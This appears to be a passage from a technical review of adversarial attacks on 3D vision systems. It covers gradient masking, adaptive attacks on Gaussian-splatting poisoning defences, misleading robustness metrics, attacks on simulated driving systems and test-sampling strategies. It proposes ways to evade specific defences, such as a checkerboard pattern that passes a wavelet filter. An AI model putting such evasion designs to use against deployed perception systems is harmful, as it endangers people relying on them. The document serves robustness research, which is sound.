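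A certificate, such as the ViewRS guarantee for viewpoints, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews the record of such defences, notes that certificates based on random smoothing usually cover only changes too small for people to see. The true robust accuracy of most systems therefore lies in a wide gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound found by attacks.

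A successful attack is easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one, because one example is enough to show that the system can fail. The result applies only to the model, renderer and camera tested. It also counts as a failure only if the altered object still deserves its original label, which may not be true of a car that looks like grass from above.

### Attacks that fail because the gradient is useless

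A gradient attack can fail against a fragile model if the gradient points nowhere useful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful derivative. Rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels, for example, gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere.
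- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the input or the network at random, so that each gradient belongs to a slightly different function.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** come from long chains of computation. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about a 10⁻¹⁵ part of it reaches the input.

An attacker can get around all of these. For example, they can round when computing the output but skip the rounding when computing the gradient.

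A useful warning sign of gradient masking, given in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, so its attack should do at least as well. The absence of warning signs proves little, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise the habit of treating five common signs as a sufficient test, because some defences mask gradients without showing them.

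In 3D work, the renderer can mask the gradient even when nobody has added a defence. With an ordinary rasteriser, as in the bonnet example, the derivative at an edge is zero whatever the classifier does. Alcorn and colleagues' search for poses seems to be an example, since random search found the target labels far more often than search using the renderer's gradients. A tester who ran only the gradient attack would have badly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

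### Have defences faced an attacker who knows about them?

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their inventors had already tried to test with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

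*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges that conclusion with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 models and did about as well or better on the rest. Even a strong standard test like AutoAttack can therefore overstate robustness considerably. The tool builds on existing techniques, so researchers still need to study each new defence.

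The defences for Gaussian fitting have not had a thorough test of this kind. *RemedyGS* (2025) uses one network to detect photographs poisoned by Poison-splat and another, the purifier, to restore them. On Mip-NeRF 360, it cut the average number of Gaussians from 7.04 million to 2.50 million, compared with 3.18 million for clean photographs. It also raised PSNR from 24.70 to 27.31 dB, close to the clean score of 27.52 dB. The paper's adaptive attack maximises

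$$S_{TV}(V')+\beta\,I(V;V')$$

where V are the clean photographs, V′ the poisoned ones, and S_TV their total variation. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one set of images reveals about the other, and β is its weight.

The second term keeps the poison close to the clean photographs, but neither the detector nor the purifier appears in the formula. With the same budget, adding this term can't raise the total variation above the maximum for the original attack. A more demanding attack would maximise

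$$S_{TV}\big(g(V')\big)+\beta\log P(\text{clean}\mid V')$$

where g is the purifier and P is the detector's estimate that a photograph is clean. Both are neural networks, so an attacker with access to them could compute the gradients. *RemedyGS* also tests its detector on poison of 50/255 to 150/255. Heavy poison should be easy to spot, and an attacker trying to avoid detection would use less.

Qiao and colleagues reused the *RemedyGS* attack to test DefenseSplat on two synthetic scenes. For a chair, their filter cut the number of Gaussians from 890,000 to 201,000, well below the 440,000 for clean photographs. The filter therefore limited the load on the server, but it barely improved image quality. PSNR rose only from 30.14 to 30.31 dB, compared with 39.08 dB for the clean scene. Qiao and colleagues attribute the poor image quality partly to running the attack for 36,000 steps.

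This attack was not designed to pass through the filter either. An attack designed to do so might use a faint checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares, aligned with the blocks that the simplest wavelet filter averages. The filter would leave this pattern unchanged. By the total-variation formula given earlier, the pattern has about 60% of the total variation of a checkerboard with single-pixel squares. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their defence against only one attack and its variant.

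Chen and colleagues tested their spectral defence against several attack budgets and on Scaffold-GS, but their main experiments include no attack designed to defeat it. With unlimited poison, the defended chair scene still had 1.86 million Gaussians, compared with 0.50 million for clean photographs, and needed 28.5 GB of memory instead of 2.8 GB. An attacker who knew about the defence might spread the poison's fine detail evenly over all directions, which would avoid the penalty for uneven detail.

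Adversarial training has been tested somewhat better. NeRFool computes its gradient from the network it attacks, so it adapts to adversarially trained weights without redesign, though Fu and colleagues tried no other attack. A model can also learn to resist one adversarial example but remain vulnerable to the method that produced it, as BEVDet did after training on Li, Lian and Chen's adversarial car.

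### Misleading scores and selected test cases

Even a correctly run attack can produce a misleading number. Qiao and colleagues varied the budget of AdvSplat's gradient-estimating attack against DepthSplat on one scene from RE10K. The table includes CLIP and DINO similarity, which compare the features that two pretrained networks extract from the rendered and real images. Lower values mean more damage for every metric except LPIPS, where higher values do.

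| Budget | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23.65 | 0.777 | 0.350 | 0.937 | 0.933 |
| 4/255 | 5.96 | 0.195 | 0.504 | 0.711 | 0.571 |
| 8/255 | 4.38 | 0.050 | 0.663 | 0.554 | 0.060 |
| 16/255 | 7.20 | 0.325 | 0.851 | 0.589 | 0.019 |

When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the rendering changed from a picture full of black patches to a nearly blank white one. PSNR rose by 2.82 dB because much of the scene was white, so the stronger attack appeared to do less harm. Suppose 60% of a scene is pure white and the rest has a brightness of 0.3. A blank white image then has a mean squared error of 0.4 × (1 − 0.3)² = 0.196, or a PSNR of about 7.1 dB, even though it shows nothing.

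Qiao and colleagues explain the rise and argue that LPIPS, CLIP and DINO together show the greater damage. LPIPS and DINO do show it, but CLIP similarity also rose slightly. Under the gradient-free attack, DINO similarity rose anomalously, from 0.802 at 4/255 to 0.908 at 8/255. With only one scene from each dataset, the images are more informative than any of these scores.

The choice of test cases can also distort a success rate. Xiao and colleagues kept only the MeshAdv renderings that both classifiers had labelled correctly, then reported how often the attack changed the label. This sensibly isolates the effect of the attack, but the result is not the classifier's overall error rate because it excludes views the classifier already got wrong.

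Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Godfrey and colleagues counted images that the model already misclassified before the attack. ResNet-50 was about 73% accurate before any attack, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 27% by their method and 0% by Xiao and colleagues'. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires knowing the accuracy before the attack and the rule for choosing the images.

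A high success rate from one fixed camera is also a poor guide to the rate from a moving one, as tests of MeshAdv and NeRFool from new views showed. How errors cluster in time also matters. Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second and an attack hides a car in 90% of them. If the frames were independent, the attack would hide the car for two whole seconds only 12% of the time. If the missed detections come in long runs, the figure could be close to 90%. A tracking program that uses detections from earlier frames could handle isolated misses but not a long run of them.

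### Does robustness to one kind of change predict robustness to another?

A direct answer would require testing the same models on pixel, viewpoint, shape and texture changes and correlating the scores. None of the attack papers described above reports such correlations, but indirect evidence suggests that robustness carries over poorly from one kind of change to another.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists as a weakness of adversarial training that it does not transfer across threat models, which are assumptions about what an attacker can change. Dong and colleagues similarly found that networks trained to resist pixel noise did poorly on ImageNet-V, which tests unusual viewpoints. This is unsurprising, because training a network to ignore pixel changes of 8/255 does not prepare it for a bus seen from underneath, a view that changes most pixels by far more.

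Zeng and colleagues tested the same two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, on several kinds of change. Pixel attacks succeeded almost every time on both, but lighting attacks succeeded twice as often on AlexNet as on ResNet-34, and material attacks more than five times as often. The pixel results could hardly have revealed these differences, because both classifiers failed almost every time.

A useful study would need models that span a wide range of pixel robustness, such as the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared. It would also need enough models to estimate the correlation precisely. If a study of ten models found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, while with 40 models it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. The analysis should also account for accuracy on unaltered images, because a better classifier may do better on every test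 without being especially robust to any particular change.

### From a wrong label to a bad manoeuvre

Most research in this field examines only the recogniser's output. Hull and colleagues surveyed 24 attack papers, some with more than one goal. Eighteen sought misclassification, 17 missed detections and 10 lower confidence, while only one each aimed at errors in motion or depth. None of these five goals concerns what a car or robot does after the error. The counts are only an approximate guide to the field, because at least two of the papers date from 2016, three years before what the survey lists as the first attacks with differentiable renderers.

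Sarva and colleagues (2023) tested whole driving systems in simulation. Their paper, also called *Adv3D*, is separate from Li, Lian and Chen's. They rebuilt 100 recorded 20-second highway scenes and simulated the car's LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with lasers. The attack changes the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead, and the system then detects vehicles, predicts their movements and plans its own path.

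To keep the shapes realistic, Sarva and colleagues describe each vehicle in a library as a grid of distances to its surface and find the main ways in which these grids differ. A new shape is

$$\mathcal G(\mathbf z)=\mathrm{MarchingCubes}(\mathbf W\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\mu)$$

where **μ** is the average grid, **W** contains the main differences, and **z** is a short list of numbers that the attacker adjusts within the range found in the library. Marching cubes is a standard method for turning such a grid into a mesh. The attack looks for the **z** that causes the most trouble in detection, prediction and planning, added up over time. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next trial, and needs no gradients.

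In an open-loop test, the car follows its recorded path whatever it detects. In a closed-loop test, it acts on its own decisions, which changes what its sensors measure next. Sarva and colleagues searched for shapes using both kinds of test, then tested all of them in closed loop. Of the two systems tested, the first detects individual vehicles and the second predicts which areas are occupied. Higher jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, means a rougher ride.

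| Closed-loop result | Original shapes | Found in open loop | Found in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, average precision | 88.2% | 88.3% | 80.1% |
| First system, jerk (m/s³) | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.401 |
| Second system, occupancy precision | 83.1% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Second system, jerk (m/s³) | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.431 |

The open-loop shapes did not reduce the first system's precision once the car drove itself. This resembles the fixed-camera problem, because the attack had fitted the shapes to measurements from a path the car no longer followed. Sarva and colleagues conclude that open-loop testing is insufficient. The contrast is less clear for the second system, where open-loop shapes made the ride almost as rough as closed-loop ones did. In another scene, where the other vehicles also reacted, the first system's precision fell from 98.7% to 59.3% with open-loop shapes and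 to 52.1% with closed-loop shapes.

A large drop in a detector's score is weak evidence that a car would drive badly. In a separate experiment on ten scenes, an attack on detection alone cut the first system's average precision from 88.7% to 69.6%, but jerk rose only from 0.294 to 0.310 m/s³, and sideways acceleration fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.239 m/s². An attack on all parts of the system together reduced average precision less, to 75.4%, but raised jerk to 0.410 m/s³ and sideways acceleration to 0.411 m/s².

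These metrics measure comfort rather than crashes. A sideways acceleration of 0.411 m/s² is about 4% of gravity, which passengers would barely notice, though a few scenes with hard braking may not show up in an average.

More recent driving attacks have mostly left this gap open. *SABER* (2025) and *R-PGA* (2026) report detection scores rather than how a car drives. *Tex3D* (2026) comes closer with robots. Its simulated arm acts on what its camera shows, and the paper counts failed tasks, which are much more direct evidence of a system failure than wrong labels.

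### Worst cases or random samples?

The case for random sampling is that it can estimate how often a system will fail. If testers draw scenes s from the conditions of actual use, with probability q(s), the share of failures in their sample estimates

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_s q(s)\,\mathbf 1[\text{the system fails in }s]$$

A worst-case search ignores q(s), so it may return a scene that will never occur. It may also exploit a defect in the simulator, which could explain why some camouflage patterns that outperformed ACTIVE in simulation no longer did so on a model car.

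Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If 1,000 random scenes produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. They would need about 3 million scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million. The estimated rate also depends on the distribution the testers choose. Alcorn and colleagues' random poses, for example, included upside-down buses. Nor does the estimate predict how often failures will occur when someone is deliberately trying to cause them.

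Sarva and colleagues compared search methods on what appears to be a single scene, judging by matching figures elsewhere in their paper. Bayesian optimisation lowered average precision from 98.7% to 50.3% in 100 trials. Random search reached 52.4% in 500 trials, and trying all 746 shapes in the library gave 52.7%. Bayesian optimisation mainly saved computing time, taking about 20 hours on a graphics card, compared with 98 for random search and 147 for the full library. The library result is more worrying than the optimised one because it shows that an existing vehicle model could reduce detection nearly as much.

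The same paper shows that a failed search can be misleading. When the attack moved the 252 vertices of a mesh directly, shifts of up to 20 cm left precision at 98.7%, and it took shifts of up to a metre to do as much damage as the realistic shapes. Sarva and colleagues suspect that the search worked poorly because it had so many parameters to adjust. A gradient attack might have succeeded with much smaller shifts, so the result doesn't show that the detector can tolerate shifts of 20 cm.

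Tests on random and adversarial viewpoints may rank models the same way more often than the debate suggests. In the ViewFool experiments, Swin-B made the fewest errors on both kinds of viewpoint, followed by ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Four networks from two papers are too few to establish a rule, and neither ranking was compared with failures in actual use.

Testers can also combine the approaches. They can use a search to find a region with many failures, sample scenes from a distribution p concentrated there, and correct for having done so:

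$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q(s_j)}{p(s_j)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{the system fails in }s_j]$$

Suppose the failures occupy a region that comes up once in a million ordinary scenes, and the search puts half its samples there. Each failure then gets a weight of about 0.000002, and 50 failures in 100 trials give the correct rate of one in a million. This works only if the testers know q reasonably well and the search has found every important region. If it misses one, the estimate will be too low.
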